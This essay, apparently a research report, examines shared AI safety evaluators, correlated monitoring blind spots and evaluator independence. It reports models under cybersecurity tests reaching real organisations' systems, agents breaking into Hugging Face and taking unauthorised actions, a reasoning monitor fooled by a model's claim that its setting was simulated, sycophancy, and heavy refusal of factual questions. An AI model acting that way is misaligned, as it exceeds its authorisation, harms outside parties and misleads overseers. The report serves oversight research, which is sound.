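Similar wording is poor evidence of METR's influence, because it could have come from other sources. The companies could read each other's frameworks, and many had made the same promises in Seoul. Governments have since added requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also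 links the frameworks to the Seoul commitments and new laws.

The methods researchers used to study backdating could help test whether an adviser spread a clause between companies. Better evidence would be an unusual clause that appeared only at companies METR had advised, soon after the advice, or drafts that showed who had suggested it. Without such evidence, a shared clause shows only that two frameworks are similar, even if the same organisation advised both companies.

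### Which shared features are sound

METR's comparison makes it possible to see which ideas have spread furthest.

| Feature | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Protections for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Security to prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Rules on when to test | 9 |
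| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Most of these features are sensible no matter who wrote them first. Testing for a model's full abilities is especially important, because a threshold is useless if the tests make the model look weaker than it is. Yet this is the least common feature in the table. A third of the frameworks also lack conditions for halting development, a step that could put a company behind its competitors. For these features, the problem is that too few companies have adopted them.

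The count is also a poor measure of how strict each feature is. For example, METR counts intentions to set up oversight as accountability. A plan for updates is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it also lets a company loosen its rules. METR's index lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, so an overseer has to check whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser.

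A more serious weakness is that many thresholds don't rest on measurable evidence of harm, because companies often don't explicitly connect a model's abilities with the harm they could cause (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Several frameworks also use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which leave a lot to the company's judgement. This vagueness could have spread through shared advice, but it could equally reflect how little anyone knows about measuring these risks.

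The frameworks also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps. The table paraphrases five companies' thresholds for biological or similar weapons, as METR quoted them in December 2025. Meta's entry is its general rule for the highest level of risk.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Not stated in the threshold |
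| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| G42 | Help that enables someone with introductory biology experience | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Implicitly, whatever else is available |

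Meta's comparison can weaken a threshold over time. Suppose two companies each develop a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the other could also enable it, so both could stay below the highest level of risk. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines avoid this problem, since a rival's new model doesn't change what was possible in 2021 or without generative AI.

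One argument for Meta's approach is that if a dangerous ability is already widely available, holding back one more model may prevent little harm while depriving people of its benefits. In its framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, Meta defends the approach as a way to focus on actual harm without needlessly hindering innovation. But if every company reasons like this, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

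OpenAI has a fixed baseline but makes a related exception. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it uses "marginal risk" to make its assessment depend partly on what other developers do. Meta's approach is similar, but there is no documented sign that either company copied the other or that a shared adviser suggested it to both. Competition is a simpler explanation, because any company would be reluctant to accept limits that its rivals ignore.

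Shared directors and evaluators probably influence how companies apply their frameworks more than what the published text says. Applying a framework means deciding whether a model's help is "significant", whether an inconclusive test counts as a pass, and how much testing is enough when a release date is close. Rivals can't read those decisions in a public document, but a shared evaluator or a director who has moved between companies may have seen several of them. An evaluator who has watched three developers treat inconclusive results as passes may stop objecting when a fourth does it. But an evaluator who has seen a developer delay a release to repeat such a test is well placed to ask the next developer to do the same. No public record shows how often either happens.

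## How a shared evaluator can miss the same problem everywhere

An evaluator can be careful and honest and still use a test that cannot detect a particular danger. If several AI companies rely on that test, they all get the same false reassurance. This is a common-cause miss, in which people overlook a problem at several companies for the same reason. Unlike contagion, it can happen without anyone tolerating a bad practice.

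Sharing an evaluator may leave each company's own chance of missing a problem unchanged but raise the chance that every company misses it at the same time. A company therefore can't see this danger in its own results.

### Four companies with the same flaw

Suppose four AI companies each have a model with the same flaw, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of missing it at any one of them. If each company has its own evaluator and the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss the flaw is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

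Now suppose one evaluator tests all four models, and half of its 10% comes from its method. In 5% of cases the flaw is of a kind that the method can't detect, however carefully the evaluator works. The other misses are ordinary slips, which happen separately at each company. If c is the chance of a blind spot, and s is the chance of a slip when there is no blind spot, then:

Chance that all four miss the flaw = c + (1 − c) × s⁴

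With c at 5%, s has to be about 5.3% to keep each company's total miss rate at 10%. The formula then gives a 5.0% chance that all four companies miss the flaw, almost all of it due to the blind spot.

| Companies at which the flaw goes unnoticed | Four independent evaluators | One shared evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | 76.5% |
| One | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Two | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Three | 0.4% | 0.05% |
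| All four | 0.01% | 5.0% |

An average of 0.4 companies miss the flaw in both columns. But the shared evaluator makes it more likely that no company misses it, because when it misses the flaw at one company, it tends to miss it at others too. So if a single unsafe release would do all the damage, sharing is somewhat safer in this example.

But separate evaluators can disagree, an advantage the table leaves out. If three of them find the flaw and someone tells the fourth company, it has a reason to look again. When the companies share their findings freely, the flaw survives only if all four miss it, which is 500 times as likely with the shared evaluator.

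The assumption that half the misses come from the method is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If the method caused only a tenth of the misses, all four companies would still miss the flaw about 1% of the time, 100 times the rate with independent evaluators.

If a company hires a second evaluator with the same 10% miss rate but an unrelated method, both miss the flaw only 1% of the time. If the second evaluator uses the same method, both miss it about 5% of the time, and adding more evaluators with that method would not lower the rate further.

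If four companies stopped sharing an evaluator and each hired its own, they would still share a blind spot if all four evaluators used the same test. It might be cheaper and safer for the companies to share two evaluators with different methods. If each method had a 5% chance of missing a flaw, independent of the other's, all four companies would miss it in about 0.25% of cases.

### Failed audits tend to have an auditor in common

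Company audits provide evidence that failures cluster around particular auditors. Francis and Michas (2013), in *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits*, studied local offices of audit firms where a client had overstated its profits and later had to correct them. The offices' other clients had less reliable accounts than clients of offices without such a failure, and the difference lasted for up to five years. Li, Qi and colleagues (2017) found that individual auditors in China who were responsible for a failed audit also did worse audits for other clients.

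Both studies call this contagion, but nothing has to pass from one client to another. An office with a weak procedure will make mistakes for many clients, and the first failure to become public may be only one of them. The studies can't easily distinguish auditors who are generally poor from competent ones using a faulty method. The difference would matter to an AI company because new staff would fix poor work but not a faulty method.

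Auditors often standardise their procedures to keep quality up, so a weakness in one procedure can recur in every audit that uses that procedure. Campbell, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *You Are Being Targeted*, looked for repeated problems in the letters that the SEC sends to companies when it finds fault with their filings. Among US companies from 2004 to 2020, those that shared an auditor or director with a company that had received a letter were more likely to get one, often on the same subject. These companies were also more likely to correct their annual reports.

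The link was stronger when the shared auditor was one of the Big 4. In the workload studies, however, clients of large audit firms suffered less than clients of small ones. A large firm can have more spare staff, which protects clients when a partner is busy, but it can also have more uniform procedures, which may expose its clients to the same mistake.

Part of the link may come from the SEC. Campbell and colleagues concluded that its staff use shared auditors and directors to decide where to look next, so companies that share them may get more scrutiny. Corrections to company reports are somewhat better evidence of a common problem, although an SEC letter could itself prompt a correction.

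### One testing company and four AI developers

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to involve only simulated targets. Google confirmed similar incidents in September. All four companies had used the same evaluator, a start-up called Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that top AI labs trust Irregular to evaluate their most capable systems.

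Most of this comes from the companies' own statements. Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) both named Irregular as the evaluator. OpenAI added that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026). Google's statement, reported in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), mentioned only a "training partner", but an Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues had led to the incidents at Google.

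| Company | Incidents reported | When they happened | When the company disclosed or confirmed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 4 | One in January 2026, the others from April | 30 July (three) and September (one) |
| OpenAI | 1 | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | May 2026 | 18 September |

In the tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online. In one scenario, Irregular also gave the fictional target a name that matched a real organisation's web address, and models from more than one company mistook the real organisation for part of the exercise.

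Accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario and said the companies' disclosures didn't describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Irregular's post didn't give a total number of incidents.

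Both accounts describe a common cause. A fault in one scenario would have reached every developer that ran it, while a fault in how Irregular connected its machines to the internet could have affected any test that used them. The second would be worse, and Anthropic's evidence points towards it.

The dates suggest that the problem lasted for months. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May, but Anthropic's reports date one to January and others to April. Nobody noticed until late July. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a Bloomberg event in November that the tests' isolation controls had not been set up. He said Irregular corrected this the same day, so the repair was evidently easy once somebody knew about the problem.

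Each developer could have found the problem without Irregular's help. Anthropic acknowledged that either side might have prevented the incidents by checking for internet access before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own idea of how the tests would run. A developer's own checks can in theory catch an evaluator's mistake, but they add little if the developer assumes that the evaluator has already checked.

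The case doesn't exactly match the four-company example, because the fault was in the containment of a test rather than in Irregular's ability to detect a danger it was looking for. Constantin argues that one badly configured environment reflects a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do.

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, describing them as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, after a longer analysis, it judged that the models had also behaved badly. They had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and kept pursuing their task when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. So the test records contained a safety problem that Anthropic had missed,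 although there is no equally detailed public analysis of the other three companies' models.

### Would separate evaluators have avoided it?

Other test environments failed in the same month for different reasons. OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's own environments and broke into Hugging Face, and Irregular was not involved. The UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access to make their conditions more like a real attacker's, and some of them used it to take actions the institute had not authorised. Separate evaluators would probably have had some failures too, but no single mistake would have reached all four developers.

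The institute's case is a smaller common-cause failure, in which one omission by a shared evaluator affected at least two companies. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. OpenAI reports that 19 unauthorised events followed, two involving its own model and the rest involving another developer's.

The institute found its problem much faster. It began the evaluation on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. An evaluator's blind spot does less damage if the evaluator also watches for unexpected activity, because it can do this without knowing in advance what the mistake will be.

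Some shared evaluators seem to have avoided such incidents. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is reassuring, but the scan may have missed something, since Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents.

### Finding a fault once and fixing it everywhere

A shared evaluator can also pass a warning from one company to others. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, which led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the incident at OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of July.

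With separate evaluators, the other developers would have had to wait for Anthropic's public report and then work out whether they had a similar problem. They wouldn't have waited long, because Anthropic published on 30 July, a day after OpenAI heard from Irregular. The greater advantage of sharing an evaluator was that Irregular knew which other companies had used the affected tests and where in the records to look.

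A shared evaluator also has more chances to see a rare event. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If something similar happened once in every 20,000 runs, a developer with 20,000 runs would have a 63% chance of recording at least one case, while an evaluator with 80,000 runs across four developers would have a 98% chance.

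However, an evaluator can have a case in its records without noticing it. Irregular ran the tests for all four developers, yet one of those clients found the problem first, and only because a different failure at a rival had prompted the client to look. Irregular explains that records of a hacking test are full of behaviour that would look suspicious anywhere else, so ordinary monitoring tools raise too many false alarms.

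Auditors sometimes learn from trouble at another client. Campbell and colleagues cite research showing that auditors did better work after being sued, and that those directly exposed to Arthur Andersen's collapse became stricter. In the closest parallel, Bills and co-authors studied goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. Companies were more likely to write down their goodwill when the SEC had sent their auditor's other clients more letters about goodwill. The auditor seems to have learned from a problem at one company what to check at the next. But in Campbell's own data, companies linked to one with a problem were still more likely to have problems on average, so learning didn't cancel out the shared weaknesses.

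A shared evaluator may be able to warn its clients much sooner than it can warn anyone else. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients beyond the three that had come forward (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that it had also been affected. Willison notes that Google had known since July and confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google explained that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

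In the meantime, outsiders could not tell how widely the fault had spread. Irregular said it had timed its own account to follow its clients' public comments. With separate evaluators, outsiders would have found the incidents just as hard to count, but no single organisation would have known about most of them and agreed to keep that information confidential.

METR may now be able to compare incidents at two AI developers from the inside. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the attack on Hugging Face, and it has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to confidential records and staff. Having seen how one developer's agents went wrong, METR should know what to look for at the other, but any weakness in how it reads the records could affect both investigations.

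### AI judges that make similar mistakes

Evaluators often use AI models to check other models' work, because tests produce more text than people can read. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those.

Using the same AI judge for every client is another possible reason a shared evaluator could miss the same problem everywhere. Switching to a different judge may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made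 more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even across companies and designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. A judge shared by several developers could therefore be more lenient towards some than others, and its results would be least reliable for the developer whose model most resembled it.

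Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers, and they tested models that are now old. Judging a long hacking test is a different task, so the figures may not carry over. Anthropic's more recent results concern this task directly. It tested whether several kinds of AI monitor would have caught its three main incidents:

- New monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.
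- Filters for cyberattacks from a released model would have blocked all three incidents.
- Filters for dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two of the three.
- Monitors that later read the model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, though they caught the others.

The last group failed because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The model and the monitor made the same mistake, which is the danger the 2025 studies suggest. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well have made it too. The filters for cyberattacks would have caught the incident, so a company would gain more by combining different kinds of monitor than by adding more of one kind.

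The information a judge receives also matters. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model involved in that incident the output of each step without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the test. Withholding a model's own explanation from some of its judges could therefore make them more independent, even if they are copies of that model. However, this was only one incident, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

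Anthropic's first search for incidents is a reason to be careful with AI reviewers in general. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, before that review had begun. A later, much larger search found all four incidents again and nothing of similar severity. But the four known incidents are a weak test of that search, because earlier methods had already found them.

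### Making a second check different

Evaluators can share a blind spot even when they have no staff, clients or software in common. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was already moving towards embedded work, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. Having more organisations test the final model would not have helped, because they would all have tested it too late.

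A review of another tester's work is only partly independent. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI needed to know whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous. The tests were expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating similar work. Assessors can find errors and suggest better tests this way, and review may be the only practical option when an experiment is expensive. But they mostly see evidence from the company's own method, so they may not notice what that method left out.

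OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to using different methods in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

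A rival is a useful second evaluator because it developed its tests separately and has a commercial reason to look for faults. Anthropic found that every model in its comparison except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear. Models from different developers can evidently have the same flaw at the same time, as in the four-company example, and nearly all of these models would have passed a test that couldn't detect sycophancy.

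Such an exchange could become less useful each time it is repeated. If each company adopts the other's best tests, both will catch more problems, but their results will no longer be independent. The same applies to the white paper on containing models during cybersecurity tests that Irregular is writing and OpenAI plans to contribute to. Common rules should make another accidental internet connection less likely and test results easier to compare. But if every evaluator checks only what the rules cover, they will all miss whatever the rules leave out.

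## Time, access and independence of evaluators who test several AI companies

An evaluator can find only what a company gives it the time and access to look for. In early 2026, METR assessed four rival developers in the same month and later described the compromises it made to do so. Its account is the best available evidence of how working with several AI companies affects an evaluator.

### Four companies and one report

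METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer.
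2. Each company shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was making progress.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

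The last step gave METR more freedom than some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. According to METR's progress report for March to June, the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR said its broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

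Four separate assessors would have struggled to reach this conclusion, because someone would have had to combine results from different tests. Some findings also depended on confidential information from every company. For example, METR reported that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which gives anyone monitoring the models something to read. To establish this, METR needed details of how each model was built, which rivals would be very reluctant to share with each other.

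A joint report also makes it easier for companies to admit problems. METR drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and it let them keep information about themselves anonymous. In a report on a single company, readers would know which company the information was about even if its name were removed.

### What METR left out

METR said it had not designed this pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave. Four companies finished, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and left.

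The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It did not tell readers about the removal of some details that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It said its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced these choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

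The missing comparisons are the most serious loss. An assessor who has seen inside all four companies is almost the only outsider who could say which is the least careful, which would be useful to governments, customers and the companies' own boards. But that assessor has a reason to keep quiet, because it has relationships with all four to protect. An assessor with only one client would have less reason to keep quiet, but would also know less about how the companies compare.

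METR may still have been right not to rank the companies. If it had planned to, those expecting to come last could have withdrawn, and the public would have learned less from a ranking of the two most careful developers than from an unranked report on four.

### A longer look at one company

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. In its next assessment, from August to October, it worked only with Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the terms and findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried out the assessment, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds details about access.

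| | February to March | August to October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Time covered | Four weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Access to unreleased models | Direct use of the most capable ones | Records and interviews only |
| Company's power over the text | Could remove or anonymise its non-public information | Could remove any non-public information |
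| What METR told readers about removals | Only those it judged highly relevant | That they had happened, and whether findings depended on them |

METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

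The extra time at Anthropic let METR find a difference between the company's private and public statements that experience at other developers would not have revealed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

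Elsewhere the narrower scope limited what METR could conclude. On Anthropic's models alone, benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Similar access to the other developers' records might have shown which explanation was right.

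Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, which told readers more about the missing material than it had in May. But outsiders still can't check the central estimate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the episode shows that a company can narrow an assessment after it has begun.

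### What evaluators run short of

In July 2026, several testers told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they had before. Researchers often had to share one connection to a model with other testers, and the AI company limited how much they could use it. Larger tests also used so much computing power that some were becoming too expensive to build.

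Adding evaluators can bring more testing methods, but if they share a fixed limit on test runs, each is less likely to see a rare behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a company allows 600 test runs a day, three evaluators share them equally, and a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in every 1,000 runs. Over 15 days, each evaluator gets 3,000 runs and has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Over five days, each gets 1,000 runs and the chance falls to 63%. If a fourth evaluator joins and the limit stays the same, each has a 53% chance over the same five days.

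Sharing an evaluator lets companies split the cost of building tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At $75,000 per flaw, a test with 20 of them would cost one developer $1.5 million, or $300,000 each if split among five. Sharing doesn't reduce the cost of running the test, because each new model has to attempt it from the beginning.

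Some time before these assessments, METR said it could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice. But it thought companies' willingness to share access and information limited its work more than its own capacity or expertise did, especially on tasks that take little staff time, such as reviewing a company's plans or placing an observer inside it.

The complaints from July mostly support METR's view. A company decides when testers can start, how many runs they get and whether to delay a release until they finish. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to result from companies being free to refuse access.

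Staff time becomes more important as companies grant more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders. If METR sent six people to each of the five developers it has worked with on risk assessments, it would need 30 people for that work alone. METR has been hiring, so this limit isn't fixed, but a company that grants such access now needs far more of METR's time than one that allows a week of tests.

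### When several models arrive at once

An evaluator can't carry unused staff time over from quiet weeks to busy ones. Suppose it has eight staff, and a proper evaluation takes 12 staff-weeks. If four companies each allow three weeks before a release and spread their releases over the year, the evaluator has 24 staff-weeks for each model, twice what it needs. If all four models arrive in the same three weeks, it needs 48 staff-weeks but has only 24.

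Shorter testing windows can weaken monitoring as much as extra clients can. With one week before each release, the same evaluator has eight staff-weeks, too few to finish even one evaluation, although its staff have little to do for most of the year. It would need longer notice, or access to models while the companies were still training them, rather than a limit on how many companies it serves.

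Real demand does seem to come in bursts. METR's list of evaluations includes six reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 31 January and 16 April 2025. It includes none between late November 2025 and late June 2026, though METR was busy with the four-company assessment for part of that time. These are publication dates, so the testing may have been more evenly spread.

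METR was busier in autumn 2026. While some of its staff were studying Anthropic's research, it published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered part of the company's August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal report. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered deeper access, so the terms they had agreed explain its limited scope at least as well as a shortage of time does.

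An overloaded evaluator has to choose between checking every company quickly and checking some properly. In the earlier 400-hour example, if it takes 60 hours to learn each company's systems, an overseer who covers all four companies catches 1.3 problems on average, while one who covers only two catches 1.5 but leaves the other two companies unchecked. A company hoping for light scrutiny could time its release for a month when the evaluator is busy. METR had said that if it missed an evaluation for lack of capacity, it would want people to blame METR and not the company. That is fair to a company that cooperated, but it also gives the company less reason to delay a release until METR has time.

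Evaluators also can't easily move between projects. METR (2026) lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its output, and its staff refer to the model by an animal codename. These precautions protect each developer's secrets, but a colleague from another project must get access before helping during a rush.

METR assessed each of four companies at a fixed time, regardless of which models the company was about to release, and intends such assessments to be repeated periodically. An evaluator working this way can choose its busy months and examine models that a company uses internally but never sells.

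The weakness of these assessments is that their findings go out of date. METR's report came out about two months after the period it described, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company would still need someone to look at an important new model that arrived between assessments.

### A state-funded evaluator

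The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies without needing any of them as a paying client. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how successive models have performed on the same kinds of task since 2023. The cybersecurity tasks have four levels of difficulty, from tasks a non-expert could do to tasks that need an expert. The autonomy tests cover basic skills, simplified AI research and simplified versions of a model copying itself to other computers.

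These charts show why it helps to have one evaluator for many models. If a different organisation had tested each model, a higher score could mean a more capable model or an easier test. The charts arrange results by release date and type of task, so they show how fast the whole field is advancing better than they show which developer has fallen behind on safety.

Tests become less useful as models master them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". When every model scores 95%, a test no longer distinguishes between them. Companies may also have trained their models on it. A long-running evaluator therefore has to add harder tasks and keep enough old ones to make comparisons possible.

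Public money protects the institute from losing income when it criticises a developer, but it doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models, which companies share voluntarily. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also be reluctant to criticise them. The institute is also tied to another evaluator, METR, which names it as both a partner and a funder. A political decision to cut the institute's budget could therefore weaken both evaluators, though METR has many other donors and would not close.

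### Do more clients make an evaluator freer?

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo gave the classic argument that a big auditor is likely to be more independent than a small one. An auditor who already knows a company can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer, so keeping the client is valuable, and the client can threaten to leave if the auditor reports a problem. But an auditor with many clients has more to lose if people discover that it kept quiet, because its other clients may leave.

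A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an evaluator has n equally valuable clients and finds something embarrassing at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client with probability r. If it keeps quiet, outsiders find out with probability p, and a share f of the other clients then leave. Its expected losses, counted in clients, are:

- Reporting: r
- Keeping quiet: p × f × (n − 1)

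If r is 30%, p is 10% and f is 50% (invented values), an evaluator with two clients expects to lose 0.3 of a client by reporting and 0.05 by keeping quiet. The two losses are equal at seven clients. With more than seven, an evaluator expects to lose fewer clients by reporting, so it has reason to report even if it cares only about keeping its clients.

AI evaluation differs from auditing in a way that could reverse this result. Listed companies must have an auditor, so a company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another. AI companies can mostly choose whether to give evaluators access, and each can see how an evaluator has treated its rivals. If a share g of the other companies withdraw access after reading a harsh report, the expected loss from reporting becomes r + g × (n − 1).

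| Clients | Loss from keeping quiet | Loss from reporting if other companies don't react | Loss from reporting if 10% of them withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

When an evaluator has many clients, the reaction of the company it criticizes hardly matters. The result depends mostly on whether g, the share of other clients who would leave after a harsh report, is larger than p × f, the chance that leniency is exposed multiplied by the share of other clients who would then leave. If g is larger, extra clients make the evaluator more cautious about criticizing. This happens in the table because exposure is so unlikely, even though exposed leniency would drive away five times as many other clients as a harsh report would.

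METR doesn't fit DeAngelo's model exactly, because it takes no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donations and a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office, so no developer can threaten its income directly. Its donors presumably want reliable information, so a reputation for leniency would cost it donations however many companies it worked with.

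METR does accept free access to the companies' models, which it describes as significant. It uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access is worth more when tests need more computing power. Having several suppliers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, which fits DeAngelo's argument. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, METR could still write its software with Anthropic's models, but it could not use them to find out what OpenAI's unreleased models do.

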